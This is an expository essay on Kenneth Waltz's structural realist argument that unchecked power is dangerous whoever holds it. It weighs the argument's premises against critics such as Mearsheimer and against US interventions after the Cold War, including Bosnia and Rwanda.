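# The Structural Realist Claim That Unbalanced Power Is Dangerous Whoever Wields It

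## Anarchy, polarity and balancing

Structural realism is a theory of international politics that explains what states do mainly by their position relative to other states, and less by their constitutions or their leaders' character. Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013), an American political scientist, gave the theory its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that a state is a potential danger to others, even when it means well, if no other state or likely coalition can check it. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he wrote that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others."

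Waltz was writing about his own country. Until 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union were each the main external check on the other's misuse of power. That December the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states. Russia, the largest, ended up with the nuclear weapons but went into a long economic slump, and no other state was close to taking the Soviet Union's place. The United States was a democracy, most of the richest countries were its allies, and its leaders believed they used its power for peace and justice. Waltz thought other governments still had good reason to be uneasy. The columnist Charles Krauthammer had coined the phrase "unipolar moment" in 1990 for the coming period, but according to *Preserving American Primacy*, a study the Pentagon later released, the idea took some years to gain wide acceptance.

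### Anarchy and self-help

Anarchy, in this literature, means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce promises. It does not imply disorder. A shopkeeper whose supplier cheats her can go to court, and the court can send bailiffs. A government whose neighbour breaks a treaty can complain to the United Nations, but the United Nations has no army of its own, and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto action. Each state therefore has to rely on self-help, protecting itself with its own arms or with allies that share its interests. Nuclear weapons changed how some states do this but, on Waltz's account, did not remove the need for it.

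In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz bases the theory on two deliberate simplifications. He treats each state as a single actor, and he assumes that each wants at least to survive. (When realists write that a state fears or wants something, they mean that its government does.) Waltz defended this approach by analogy with economics. An economist can work out how competition affects prices without knowing how any particular firm is run, because firms that ignore the market tend to fail. Similarly, one can work out the pressures on a state with dangerous neighbours without knowing who governs it. The method does not predict individual decisions, which Waltz said would require a separate theory of foreign policy.

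Waltz started from states' positions in the international system because of a pattern in the record of wars. Tribes, petty principalities, empires, nations and street gangs have all fought them. Many historians blame the First World War on two closely matched alliances, and many blame the Second on the failure of threatened states to form an alliance in time. If every sort of regime goes to war, and opposite alliance patterns can both end in war, then the cause must lie partly in the anarchy common to all these cases.

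Anarchy never changes, so it cannot explain why some decades are bloodier than others. Waltz accepted this. He argued that anarchy explains why war has recurred over the millennia, but that each particular war needs its own explanation. He used the distribution of capabilities, the one part of the structure that varies, to explain the differences between periods.

### Poles

Capabilities are the resources a state can use to get what it wants. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth write in *Unipolarity, state behavior, and systemic consequences* that a state conventionally counts as a pole if it has an especially large share of the world's capabilities and excels in every component of them. They list these components as population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might and the competence of its institutions. A system with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar,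 and one with more than two is multipolar. They report that scholars largely agree that the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s.

The test concerns only resources. Unipolarity therefore differs from empire and hegemony, which are political relationships in which one state directs others. A state can be the only pole and still fail to get its way. *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from Defense Priorities, an American institute that favours a more restrained foreign policy, points out that Afghanistan, one of the poorest countries in the world, wore down Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States in turn. Afghans cared more about the outcome than the invaders did.

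Waltz thought that the number of poles affects the kind of mistakes great powers make. With several poles, nobody can be sure who will side with whom, and allies of similar strength cannot risk losing one another. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war because its partner's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of Europe, and Russia was tied to France in much the same way. With two poles, the lines are clear and allies matter less. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States opposed its two main allies and put one of them under heavy financial pressure, at no risk to its own safety. Great powers therefore tend to miscalculate in a multipolar system and overreact in a bipolar one, where each superpower treats every distant quarrel as its business. Waltz judged overreaction the lesser evil, since its worst results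 are financial loss and "possibly the fighting of limited wars". Those wars include Korea and Vietnam, so overreaction could still do great harm.

A sole pole faces neither problem in the old form. It has no equal to misjudge and no rival to overreact to.

### Balancing

Balancing means opposing a stronger state, and there are two ways to do it. In internal balancing, a state builds up its own strength by raising troops, buying weapons or investing in military technology. In external balancing, it looks for allies or tries to keep its rival from finding any. The Cold War was mostly a contest of internal balancing. The Soviet Union could put more soldiers into Europe, so the United States answered with nuclear weapons and better technology. Alliances mattered less because, as Defense Priorities notes, there was no third great power whose choice of side could have shifted the balance of power.

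The wars against Napoleon show both methods and how slowly they can work. France beat Austria and Prussia so thoroughly between 1805 and 1809 that both supplied troops for its invasion of Russia in 1812. Prussia had meanwhile been reforming its army. When the Russian campaign destroyed Napoleon's forces, Prussia changed sides and Austria followed in August 1813. Together with Russia, Sweden and Britain, they defeated him at Leipzig that October and entered Paris the next spring. Britain had also joined earlier coalitions against Habsburg Spain and Bourbon France, and would later join others against Germany, each time to keep any one power from dominating the Continent and then challenging the Royal Navy.

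The coalition against Napoleon split after its victory. In January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against Prussia and Russia, their recent partners, and only Napoleon's return from exile reunited the coalition. Waltz counted four grand coalitions that collapsed once they had won, two against Napoleon and one in each world war. He inferred that fear of a common enemy holds allies together and that they grow wary of one another when the enemy is gone. He expected that after 1991 other states would likewise balance against the United States sooner or later. He declined to say when, because he held that a theory of structure can predict that a balance will return but not the date.

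The Napoleonic case only partly supports him. For years the neighbours of the strongest state in Europe submitted to it or fought alongside it. When they did fight against it, they were fighting a conqueror, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone whether they were reacting to French strength or French conduct. This ambiguity leaves room for Stephen Walt's rival thesis, balance of threat, which holds that states oppose the most threatening state, whether or not it is the strongest.

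Arming and allying can also backfire. Measures that make one state safer usually make others less safe, and the others cannot be certain that the measures are defensive. This problem is called the security dilemma. For example, missiles in fixed silos can be destroyed by an enemy's missiles. A government therefore builds extra ones so that some will survive, and the enemy sees only the larger number.

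Preventive war is war that a government starts because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. Immanuel Kant, whom Waltz quotes, thought that a stronger neighbour could injure a weaker country simply by being stronger, "prior to any action at all", and that in a state of nature the weaker country would be justified in attacking. Such an attack has a chance only while the gap in power is still narrow enough, so preventive war is mainly a danger while one state is pulling ahead.

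### Classical, structural and offensive realism

Realists agree that power dominates international politics but disagree about why. Classical realists explained it by human nature. Hans Morgenthau, the best known of them, traced conflict to people's desire for scarce goods and for power over others. In Waltz's reading, Morgenthau could have explained the struggle for power by scarcity alone but kept returning to the desire to dominate.

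Waltz's structural realism does not rely on a desire for power to explain conflict. He accepted that some states may seek power for its own sake, but argued that even if every state sought only its own safety, there would still be arms races, alliances and occasional wars, because no state could be sure of the others. Power is therefore a means, and a sensible government wants an appropriate amount of it. Weakness may invite an attack, and excessive strength may lead other states to arm and join forces.

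In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer develops offensive realism from nearly the same premises as Waltz. He argues that a government can never know how much power will be enough, because it does not know what its rivals intend now or will intend in twenty years. The safest state is the one nobody can challenge, so great powers look for chances to gain on their rivals and would like to dominate. He thinks global control is out of reach, mainly because armies cannot easily cross oceans against a defended shore, so the most a state can realistically seek is hegemony in its own region. He therefore expects even a prudent state to keep seeking power past the point where Waltz expects it to stop, until opposition from others would make further expansion do it more harm than good.

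One of Waltz's examples fits Mearsheimer's theory better than Waltz's own. In *America as a Model for the World*, Waltz (1991) argues that states in similar positions behave alike whatever their ideology. His example is the early 1960s, when the United States undertook the largest peacetime military build-up the world had seen and the Soviet Union soon copied it. But the United States was already well ahead in strategic weapons, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was trying to cut his conventional forces, so a state content with an appropriate amount of power would have had little reason to start the build-up.

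Realists give different reasons for thinking that unbalanced power is dangerous "whoever wields it". Classical realists can accept the phrase because they think all rulers want power, and offensive realists can accept it because they think even a frightened state will try to dominate. For Waltz, the claim should follow from states' positions alone, because weaker states cannot know what the strongest will do next, and so its virtues do not reassure them. But his 2000 essay also appeals to the American founders' warnings about power without checks and balances, and holds that concentrated power arouses distrust because it is so easily misused. This is a claim about how people behave when they have power, and it needs different evidence.

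### How lopsided power was in the 1990s

Military spending is a crude measure of strength, but it shows the size and the origin of the American lead. The State Department's office of International Information Programs published shares of the world total for the decade in which the Cold War ended:

| Share of world military spending | 1987 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27% | 33% |
| NATO, including the United States | 44% | 54% |
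| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 35% | 8% |
| East Asia | 9% | 21% |

The American share rose by six points and the Eastern European share fell by twenty-seven. Over much the same period, the United States was cutting its military budget, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary for 1998, which put the American share at more than a third. The United States gained its large lead over other countries largely because its rival collapsed.

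By 2000 the gap had grown. *Military expenditure and arms production* (Sköns, Loose-Weintraub and colleagues, 2001) estimates world military spending that year at about $798 billion. The United States accounted for 37 per cent of it, according to *SIPRI Yearbook Details Global Arms Spending* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2001). Sköns and colleagues found that Russia accounted for 6 per cent and that, after two years of steep increases, its budget was still only a tenth larger than France's.

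The United States could maintain its lead cheaply because its economy was so large. It produced between a fifth and a quarter of the world's output in 2009, depending on the method of currency conversion. According to figures compiled by Ikenberry and colleagues, it spent roughly 4 per cent of its output on defence that year, compared with an average of nearly 10 per cent between 1950 and 1970. Its budget for military research and development was about seven times the combined budgets of Japan, Germany, France and Britain.

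Those four were American allies, which matters as much as the size of the gap. Unbalanced power, in the sense used here, is power that no state or likely coalition can check. In 1997 NATO members accounted for more than half of the world's military spending, and Japan was bound to Washington by a separate treaty, so most of the countries rich enough to build a counterweight were already on the American side. A coalition against the United States was conceivable but had few plausible members.

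Nuclear deterrence continued to check American power after the Soviet Union collapsed, but comparisons of military budgets leave it out. Russia could still destroy American cities, and Waltz argued that even a very small nuclear arsenal is a strong deterrent. At the end of the 1990s, China had five to seven missiles able to reach almost any target in the United States and a dozen or more that could hit its west coast. Waltz doubted that any president would try to destroy them all and risk losing Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego if some had been missed.

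## Waltz's argument, premise by premise

Waltz never set this argument out in steps. He made it over about ten years, often in passing, in articles mainly about other subjects, such as whether democracy brings peace or why NATO outlived the Soviet Union. Some parts of the argument are much better supported than others.

### From 1991 to 2000

In *America as a Model for the World* (1991), Waltz argued that similarly placed states behave alike. This claim gave him little help with what followed the Soviet collapse, because no other state then held a position like America's. He had already noticed that allies were uneasy, though. One of his notes cites a September 1991 *New York Times* report headlined "France to U.S.: Don't Rule".

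In an interview at the London School of Economics on 7 May 1993, Waltz said openly that nobody could hold the United States in check and that this was "dangerous for us and for the world" (Halliday and Rosenberg 1998, *Interview with Ken Waltz*). He thought that the country would be inclined to intervene by force, that its interventions would disturb more and more governments, and that these governments would begin to balance against it.

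In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (2008, first published in autumn 1993), Waltz held that bipolarity endured in an altered state, because Russia still took care of itself and no new great power had emerged. He also held that, with Russia in decline, no other country kept the United States in check. By 2000 he was calling the system unipolar, but his worry was the same. His argument depended on whether anyone could stop the strongest state, not on the exact number of poles.

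The 2000 essay contains two versions of the claim. In a passage on democracy, Waltz writes that one may believe, with Kant, that republics are mostly good states and that unbalanced power is a danger "no matter who wields it". Fifteen pages later, he calls it only a "potential danger to others". The 1993 remark included Americans among those in danger and did not use the word "potential". These differences affect what would count as evidence for the claim.

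### The five steps

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Without counterweights, a country's internal impulses prevail. During the Cold War each superpower had to consider how the other would react. Take the rival away, and a government's actions depend more on its own elections, lobbies, ideals and ambitions. Waltz says that this happens whether the urges are liberal or not. It can only be a matter of degree. He told Halliday and Rosenberg that military spending has its roots as much in domestic politics as in international politics, and that he had opposed the Vietnam War because the United States had no important interest there. The Soviet Union was at full strength during that war, so a counterweight does not stop a government from acting on bad impulses. At most it makes some of them too costly.

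2. Those impulses vary, and danger no longer disciplines them. A constant threat produces a constant policy. Western Europe could rely on American protection for decades because the United States thought that protecting it served American security. Once the threat has gone, policy can follow whatever the government happens to care about that year. Waltz's example is Bosnia, where he says the United States acted only after a senator made the war an election issue.

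3. The strong define peace and justice to their own liking. They need not be hypocrites to do this. Kant held that no state has a right to interfere in another's internal arrangements, but Waltz quotes a senior official of the Reagan administration who recalled that it had debated this question and decided that it did have such a right where the other government was undemocratic. In the 1980s the United States mined Nicaraguan waters and then denied the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which it had previously accepted. It also invaded Panama in breach of the charter of the Organization of American States, of which it had been a principal sponsor. The Soviet Union still existed, but no state in Central America could resist, and Waltz treats the region as a sample of how the United States behaves where nothing checks it.

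4. Weaker states must worry about future conduct even if present conduct is moderate. Governments change, and no higher authority can hold a new government to the promises of the old one. Waltz grants that a dominant power may behave with restraint, and says that others will worry anyway. Even friends did so during the Cold War. From the 1950s Western European governments had growing doubts that the United States would risk its own cities to defend them, and Japan had similar doubts from the 1970s. They were afraid that America would abandon them, not that it would attack them, but the cause was the same: they could not know what a future president would do.

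5. Some states will therefore try to restore a balance. The words "some" and "try" matter. Waltz expects a strong tendency among major states to balance when they have to. He accepts that many states will instead side with the strongest, a choice known as bandwagoning, or will be too weak and divided to resist. Nor does balancing have to be quick. He reminded Halliday and Rosenberg that Germany and Austria-Hungary allied in 1879 and that France and Russia did not complete a formal alliance against them until 1894. His forecast that others would in time balance American power goes further than this step, and the danger does not depend on it.

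Waltz traces the danger of unbalanced power both to what the strongest state does and to what other states fear it may do. These two claims need different evidence. A list of American interventions supports the claim about conduct, but it does not prove that governments in Paris or Beijing were afraid, and they could have been afraid without any interventions. Waltz moves between the claims so easily that evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for both.

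The step about fear also leaves out a comparison. Every state is uncertain about every other, so uncertainty alone cannot set the strongest state apart. The strongest state differs because others could do little if their worst guess about it turned out to be right. Waltz and Stephen Walt disagree about whether this worries a government more than a weaker but hostile neighbour does.

### Dangerous to whom

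The most direct danger is to weaker states. In an interview that The National Interest quoted, Waltz said that the United States had fought six wars in about twenty years, all against small and weak countries such as Grenada and Panama. He disliked this but called it "expected behavior" for a dominant power. Waltz also points to Chile, where the United States undermined the elected president, Salvador Allende, without openly using force. Powerful states can often get their way without fighting, so a count of wars understates the harm they do to others.

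Danger to peace among the great powers is harder to derive, because a world with only one great power can't have a war between great powers. The risk has to come from a rising state that becomes strong enough to fight the leader, or that the leader fights to stop from rising. Waltz believed that fear of a rising state had mattered before. He described the First World War as, in an important sense, a preventive war all around, in which Germany feared Russia's growth, and France and Britain feared Germany's.

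Waltz says that unipolarity is the least durable arrangement of power, but a short-lived arrangement can end without a war. According to *Unrest Assured*, an article on whether unipolarity is peaceful, Waltz's early work counted a system as stable only if it was both durable and peaceful, but he later defined stability as durability alone. In the 2000 essay he expected nuclear weapons to keep the peace among the states they protected, even while China and Japan rose. On his account, unbalanced power poses only a limited threat to peace among great powers, and most of that threat would come as the imbalance ended.

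Unbalanced power can also harm the state that has it. Waltz held that the characteristic vice of a sole great power is overextension, in which it takes on too many tasks abroad and weakens itself in the long run. He cites the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, who examined 336 political systems and agreed with an earlier writer, Robert Wesson, that empires decay mainly because they misuse power, and that they misuse it because it is concentrated. Waltz told Halliday and Rosenberg that military power also has limits where strength is not the problem. If force were enough, he said, England should have been able to pacify Northern Ireland.

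Even if a state that overextends itself eventually loses its lead, that does nothing for the people it conquers in the meantime. Waltz also names republican Rome, tsarist Russia and liberal Britain as states whose expansion was hard to stop, and all three expanded for generations. The invasion of Panama killed Panamanians and did the United States very little harm, so a state may also hurt others for a long time without hurting itself.

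### What "potential" does to the claim

Calling power a potential danger means that the state holding it could do serious harm, that nobody could stop or punish it, and that others therefore depend on its choices. It doesn't mean that harm is likely. Suppose an employer can dismiss anyone without notice or reason. The staff have grounds for concern, and will probably be careful about what they say, even if he has never dismissed anybody. Ten years without a dismissal don't prove that they were wrong to worry, because he could have dismissed someone at any time.

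In this form the claim is almost certainly true, but modest. It would apply even to a perfectly benevolent superpower, and no record of good behaviour could refute it. Because it does not specify how likely the danger is, a weak state cannot use it to decide how much to spend on arms.

Waltz often said more than this. In 2000 he wrote that the United States would continue to act in ways that sometimes frightened others until something balanced its power. In 1993 he hoped the United States would show forbearance and let other countries make their own mistakes, but added that he "would not bet on it". These are forecasts, so events can count against them. They also need evidence beyond the fact that no one could stop the United States, such as how powerful states have usually behaved.

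### The analogy with checks and balances at home

Waltz draws part of that support from domestic politics. He cites the American founders' warnings, then asks whether unbalanced power is any less dangerous between countries than within one. He does not spell out the analogy, and it holds only in part.

Within a country, checks on power belong to a system that everyone involved has accepted. An American president needs Congress to vote him money, and a court can strike down his orders. Officials can resist him without raising an army, and he usually complies because his authority comes from the same constitution as theirs. Ordinary people don't need to arm themselves against one another either.

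No constitution limits power between states, so countries can check a strong one only by balancing against it, which can set off an arms race or a war. The founders thought people misuse power when nobody can stop them. This may well be true abroad, and could be even more true there because a foreign population has no court to appeal to. But the founders' remedy was a constitution, which divides power while keeping the peace, whereas a balance of power divides it among armed rivals. The danger of unbalanced power is therefore not enough to show that balanced power is safer.

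The analogy can even work against Waltz. The founders divided the government's powers, but they did not want several armies competing inside one country. In *Globalization and American Power*, an article for The National Interest, Waltz praises the sovereign state as the best organisation found so far for keeping peace internally, and points to China in the 1920s and 1930s as a warning of what happens when a state starts to fade away. People who think a dominant power keeps order in the world can use the sovereign state as their model. Waltz would answer that a government has duties to its citizens, which they can often enforce, and that a dominant state has no such tie to foreigners.

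One can also use the analogy to ask whether the strongest state's own constitution might restrain it abroad. In the 1993 interview, Halliday suggested to Waltz that the American people and Congress held the country in check pretty well. Waltz replied that in the months before the 1991 war against Iraq, Senator Patrick Moynihan and his staff had asked what the relevant government offices had done to learn how embargoes work and how long they take. Waltz said the offices had done nothing, and that some officials feared the crisis might end before American troops arrived. The Senate then narrowly approved the war.

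The story shows that Congress failed to stop one war that Waltz thought unnecessary, but not that it was unable to. The vote was narrow, which suggests that Congress might have stopped the war. It would have been better for Waltz to reply that members of Congress answer to American voters, so they are likely to object when a war takes American lives or money and less likely to object when the harm falls on foreigners. Internal checks would then protect the dominant state from overextension better than they protected weak states from the dominant state.

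Waltz thought internal checks had some value. He wrote in 2000 that peace depends on a delicate balance of internal and external restraints, and that democracies no doubt have fewer faults than other governments. But as Prichard (2024) notes, he rejected the argument that the spread of democracy would bring peace. He could therefore agree with Kant that republics are good states and still fear a very strong one.

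### If structure does not determine conduct

The most serious problem for the argument is internal to Waltz's theory. The argument relies on the pressure that states put on one another, but the strongest state in a unipolar system feels that pressure least. Waltz says that structures "shape and shove" but do not determine what states do, and that a state stronger than any other can decide for itself whether to conform to structural pressures, with little to fear in the short run. The theory therefore explains least about the state whose conduct the argument warns against.

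Waltz had faced this problem himself with NATO. He had expected the alliance to dwindle after the Cold War and eventually disappear, since the enemy it guarded against had gone. Instead it took in new members. He attributed his mistake to "an underestimation of America's folly" and said that the case showed the limitations of structural explanations, not their defects. That was candid, but it left the theory compatible with almost any outcome. Waltz could have explained an American withdrawal as a response to structure, and he could explain the decision to stay and take on more commitments as the folly usual in unchecked powers.

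The same looseness affects the first step of the argument. If internal impulses prevail when nobody can check a state, the state's behaviour depends on what those impulses are. Nothing in the distribution of power would have prevented Americans in the 1990s from tiring of foreign commitments and paying little attention to the rest of the world. When Waltz says that the United States behaved as unchecked powers usually do, he is generalising from history. The generalisation may be right, but he did not derive it from anarchy and the number of great powers.

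Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, traces the difficulty to Waltz's foundational choice not to assume that states are rational actors. Many realists do assume this, meaning that states understand their surroundings and think intelligently about how to survive. Such states still make mistakes, because they have to guess at one another's strength and intentions, but they do not often ignore what they know. Waltz thought foreign policy too complicated for precisely calculated decisions, and he saw too many great powers act against their own interests. He relied instead on selection, in which states that follow successful practices tend to rise and the others tend to fall behind.

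Mearsheimer sees three problems with Waltz's choice not to assume that states act rationally. First, the theory cannot explain what particular states do without borrowing a theory of domestic politics. Second, it cannot reliably explain international outcomes, because these mostly result from what great powers do. If great powers often act foolishly, there is little reason to expect them to balance in time. They did not do so against Prussia between 1862 and 1870, or against Germany in the 1930s. Third, if reckless states are common, prudent ones have reason to behave more aggressively than Waltz advises. Mearsheimer concludes that the theory works best as advice on how states should behave.

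Selection is also weaker for a dominant state. A foolish state fails because others exploit its mistakes, and if no other state is strong enough to do so, the punishment may be slow or may never come. A small country that misjudges its neighbour can lose its independence within weeks, but by Waltz's own account the United States risked little in the short run when it enlarged NATO against his advice.

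Waltz's usual reply was that his theory explains outcomes, not individual policies, and that we can learn from it "a small number of big and important things". As early as 1988, he said that neorealism adds the effects of structure to state-level explanations, and he never claimed that structure replaced them. This defends the theory against the charge that it failed to predict a particular decision, but it does little to support the claim that unbalanced power is dangerous, because that claim is partly about what one state will decide.

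A stronger reply treats the lack of structural determination as part of the argument. In a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF (2016), a forum for historians and political scientists, one contributor rejected the charge that Waltz's followers could not make sense of recent American policy. He argued that the end of the Cold War had left the United States with no major power to check it, which allowed domestic factors such as ideological fixations and interest groups to have greater influence. On this view, the structure explains why domestic politics matter so much in the strongest state.

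Waltz compares states to firms. Competition limits what most firms can charge, whoever owns them, but a monopolist has room to choose. He may overcharge, let the product get worse or treat his customers well out of kindness. Economists can't predict which he will do, but they can say that his character matters more than it would in a competitive market, and that his customers have nowhere else to go. Likewise, Waltz's theory can't predict what an unchecked state will do, and weaker states have reason to fear that uncertainty.

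This reply makes the argument consistent, but it supports only the modest version of the claim, that others are exposed to the strongest state's choices. To show that those choices are likely to be harmful, Waltz needs evidence about which impulses tend to win inside states that face no danger and how power affects the people who hold it, and he cannot derive either from anarchy.

The reply also does not address Mearsheimer's point about prudent states. If powerful states are often reckless and balancing often comes too late, a government that wants to be safe should try to be much stronger than everyone else, so that it need not rely on allies. It should even consider preventive war against a rising rival. Mearsheimer uses the example of the United States and China, and says that in Waltz's world it makes sense for Washington to pursue risky policies to keep its lead. So a warning about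 unbalanced power can persuade each government to seek that power for itself, if only to keep it from somebody worse. Waltz would have answered that reaching for too much power provokes the opposition that defeats it. That answer works only if the opposition can form before the leader gets too far ahead for any coalition to catch up.

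## Why a state without rivals acts capriciously

Waltz wrote that a state's policy can become "capricious" when the state faces no serious threat. He meant that presidents' choices, though not random, no longer follow from the country's vital interests, so other governments find them hard to predict.

### How safety changes policy

A serious threat gives a government a way to rank its priorities. American presidents from Truman to Reagan disagreed about a great deal, but they all made containing the Soviet Union a high priority and could judge a request for troops or money by whether it served that purpose.

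Once a rival no longer threatens the country, a president has much less reason to put one crisis ahead of another. In 1991 General Colin Powell, then the most senior American military officer, joked that he was running out of enemies and was "down to Castro and Kim Il Sung". The United States took on more commitments instead of bringing its forces home, and it intervened far from its own territory, using power well beyond what its basic security required (Defense Priorities, 2025). Domestic politics and ambition now had more influence on where it acted. *The Roots of Washington’s Addiction to Military Force* (Toft and Kushi, 2023) partly attributes this to "unipolar inertia". American officials had grown used to intervening during the Cold War and believed that it had helped them win, so they kept intervening, now to protect human rights and spread democracy.

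Mistakes do a safe state little harm at first, so its government is slow to correct them. Toft (2017) argues that failure abroad has never threatened the existence of the United States, and that politicians gain by looking tough and can usually blame others when an intervention goes wrong. By her account, strong states won 88 per cent of their wars against weak ones in the first half of the nineteenth century but fewer than half after 1950, yet American interventions became more frequent. According to a chapter on threat inflation published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, most Americans pay for a failed war only through slightly higher taxes or public debt. During the Vietnam War, young men facing conscription had a strong reason to learn about the war, and many came to oppose it, but the United States ended conscription in 1973.

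Each new commitment also creates people with an interest in keeping it. The Cato chapter gives the example of long-term alliances, which support a network of officials, foundations and think tanks on both sides of the ocean whose work depends on there being a threat. Members of Congress with military bases in their districts have a similar interest in keeping them. A government that has publicly called a place important may also fight to protect its reputation, even for a country it would not otherwise have chosen to defend.

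### Bosnia

The war in Bosnia began in April 1992, as Yugoslavia was breaking up. George H. W. Bush's administration regarded it as a European problem. Bill Clinton criticised that policy as a candidate, but in his first two years in office he did little to end the war beyond helping NATO enforce a no-fly zone and brokering an alliance between Bosnia's Muslims and Croats.

Policy changed in the summer of 1995. In July, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, which the United Nations had declared a safe area. Later that month Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate and a candidate for president, won a large majority there for a bill to end the arms embargo on Bosnia. Clinton vetoed it. At the end of August NATO began heavy bombing of the Bosnian Serbs, and in November the warring parties agreed to peace at Dayton, Ohio.

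Waltz attributes the change to Dole's campaign and to American leaders' wish to go on leading in Europe. This explanation is probably too simple. Srebrenica would have put pressure on any president, and Clinton had also promised American troops to help the UN peacekeepers if they had to withdraw. Ending the embargo would probably have made them leave, and bombing may have seemed safer than keeping that promise under fire. The promise had required no immediate action when Clinton made it, but it had given the United States a stake in the war.

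The case does support Waltz in one respect. Bosnia mattered no more to American safety in 1995 than in 1992, but the United States went from barely intervening to bombing and then sending about 20,000 soldiers. Later events also show how commitments grow. Clinton said the troops would stay for about a year, but NATO did not hand over its peacekeeping mission to the European Union until the end of 2004. In 1999, when Serbia attacked the Albanian population of Kosovo, NATO governments argued that the alliance's credibility was at stake and fought a second war in the Balkans.

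### Rwanda

In April 1994 Rwanda's Hutu-led government and its militias began murdering the country's Tutsi minority, killing at least half a million people in about a hundred days. The United Nations had about 2,500 peacekeepers there. After Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its contingent, and the Security Council, with American support, voted to cut the force to 270. For weeks, American officials avoided publicly calling the killing genocide, partly because the word might have obliged them to act.

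The United States stayed out of Rwanda mainly because of Somalia, where eighteen American soldiers had died in a battle in October 1993. Clinton announced a withdrawal from Somalia within days. In May 1994, during the Rwandan genocide, he signed a directive that set strict conditions on American support for peacekeeping. In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro describes the United States in these years as defending the existing order everywhere except in Africa, from which it largely disengaged after leaving Somalia. *Integrated Realism and Hegemonic Military Intervention in Unipolarity* (2003) also notes that the United States stayed out of several African and post-Soviet crises.

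Toft and Kushi suggest that the United States kept intervening in the 1990s because pulling back would have meant standing by during mass murder. They name Rwanda among their examples, but the United States did stand by there. It intervened in Bosnia, where the war killed about 100,000 people over more than three years, far fewer than died in Rwanda. But Bosnia was in Europe, where NATO's reputation was at stake, and a presidential candidate had taken up its cause.

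Somalia complicates the idea that safe states are slow to correct mistakes. Clinton reversed course almost at once because American soldiers had died and Congress was angry. A dominant state can therefore learn quickly, but what it learns depends on who suffers from its decisions. When the United States stayed out of Rwanda in 1994, Rwandans suffered the consequences, and the decision did American politicians little harm.

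A rival would not necessarily have made the United States rescue the Tutsi. During the Cold War, the United States did not stop the Khmer Rouge from killing well over a million Cambodians, or Burundi's army from killing perhaps 100,000 Hutu or more in 1972. Rivalry gave governments reasons to intervene in poor countries, but preventing massacres was seldom one of them. Rwanda shows that a state free from threats can fail to act as easily as it can intervene, so the mechanism is hard to test on single cases.

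### Counting wars and interventions

Monteiro counted four interstate wars that the United States fought between 1990 and 2011: against Iraq in 1991, Serbia in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq again from 2003. It was at war in 13 of those 22 years, or 59 per cent. For the Cold War, he added the American and Soviet records together and found war in 14 of 88 "great power years", or 16 per cent.

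The Cold War figure combines two countries, but even if the United States had fought in all fourteen of those years, it would have been at war for 32 per cent of the Cold War, far below the 59 per cent recorded afterwards. That later figure depends heavily on the war in Afghanistan, which accounts for eleven of the thirteen years and began after an attack on American soil. From 1990 to 2000 the United States was at war in only two of eleven years, or 18 per cent, which matches Monteiro's average for the great powers between 1816 and 1945. The number of wars entered is less sensitive to one long war. The United States entered four in 22 years, while the two superpowers together entered three in the 44 years of the Cold War.

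*Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) describes a Tufts University dataset of almost 400 American interventions between 1776 and 2019, more than a quarter of them after the Cold War. The cases range from wars and occupations to humanitarian assistance, according to Data Is Plural (2023), a newsletter about datasets. They also include threats and displays of force, such as sending an aircraft carrier to the Mediterranean. Tufts Now (2023), the university's news service, counts 114 interventions after 1989, or about 3.8 a year. That is about 50 percent more than the Cold War rate of nearly 2.5 a year given in *Empire by Numbers* (Holmes, 2025), an antiwar website's admiring review of Toft and Kushi's book.

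A third count shows a much steeper rise. Toft (2017) used a list from the Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators.

| Source | What it counts | Cold War | After the Cold War |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unrest Assured* | Share of years in interstate wars | 16% (both superpowers) | 59% (1990–2011) |
| Military Intervention Project | Threats, displays and uses of force | Nearly 2.5 a year | About 3.8 a year (1990–2019) |
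| Congressional Research Service list | Deployments of American forces abroad | 46 (1948–1991) | 188 (1992–2017) |

The last row probably exaggerates the increase. American law has required presidents to report many deployments to Congress since 1973, and the service relies on those reports, so recent operations are more likely to appear on its list and can appear more than once. The size of the increase also depends heavily on what counts as a case. An earlier tally on the Center for Strategic Studies' *MIP Research* page listed more than 500 interventions, over a third of them after 1999. In the refined dataset, 72 of 393 (18 per cent) date from 2000 or later. All these counts still show an increase.

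Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, tested whether the increase merely continued an earlier trend. They found that interventions rose significantly after 1990 in a statistical model that accounts for previous interventions and other likely causes. They conclude that unipolarity may draw the dominant state, though not necessarily the rest of the world, into more disputes. Except for the 2017 list, these results share a dataset and some of its compilers, so they are less independent than they look.

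The timing of US interventions fits Waltz's argument better than their total number does. Figures from Tufts Now imply about 42 interventions in the 1990s, or 4.2 a year, against 3.6 a year from 2000 to 2019. The United States thus intervened more often in the decade when it had least to fear. Kushi and Toft similarly argue that if security threats were the main reason for intervening, one would expect fewer interventions when the country has no equal.

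The kind of intervention changed too. According to Responsible Statecraft's *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history* (2022), the United States generally matched its opponents' level of hostility until the Cold War ended, then escalated while they de-escalated. It used force or went to war in 30 interventions in the post-9/11 period, and the dataset shows none in recent years that stopped at threats or displays of force. The same article ranks the Cold War and the years 1868–1917 as the most active periods, with the post-9/11 period third. If that ranking goes by totals, it is compatible with the yearly rates, because the Cold War lasted more than twice as long as the post-9/11 period.

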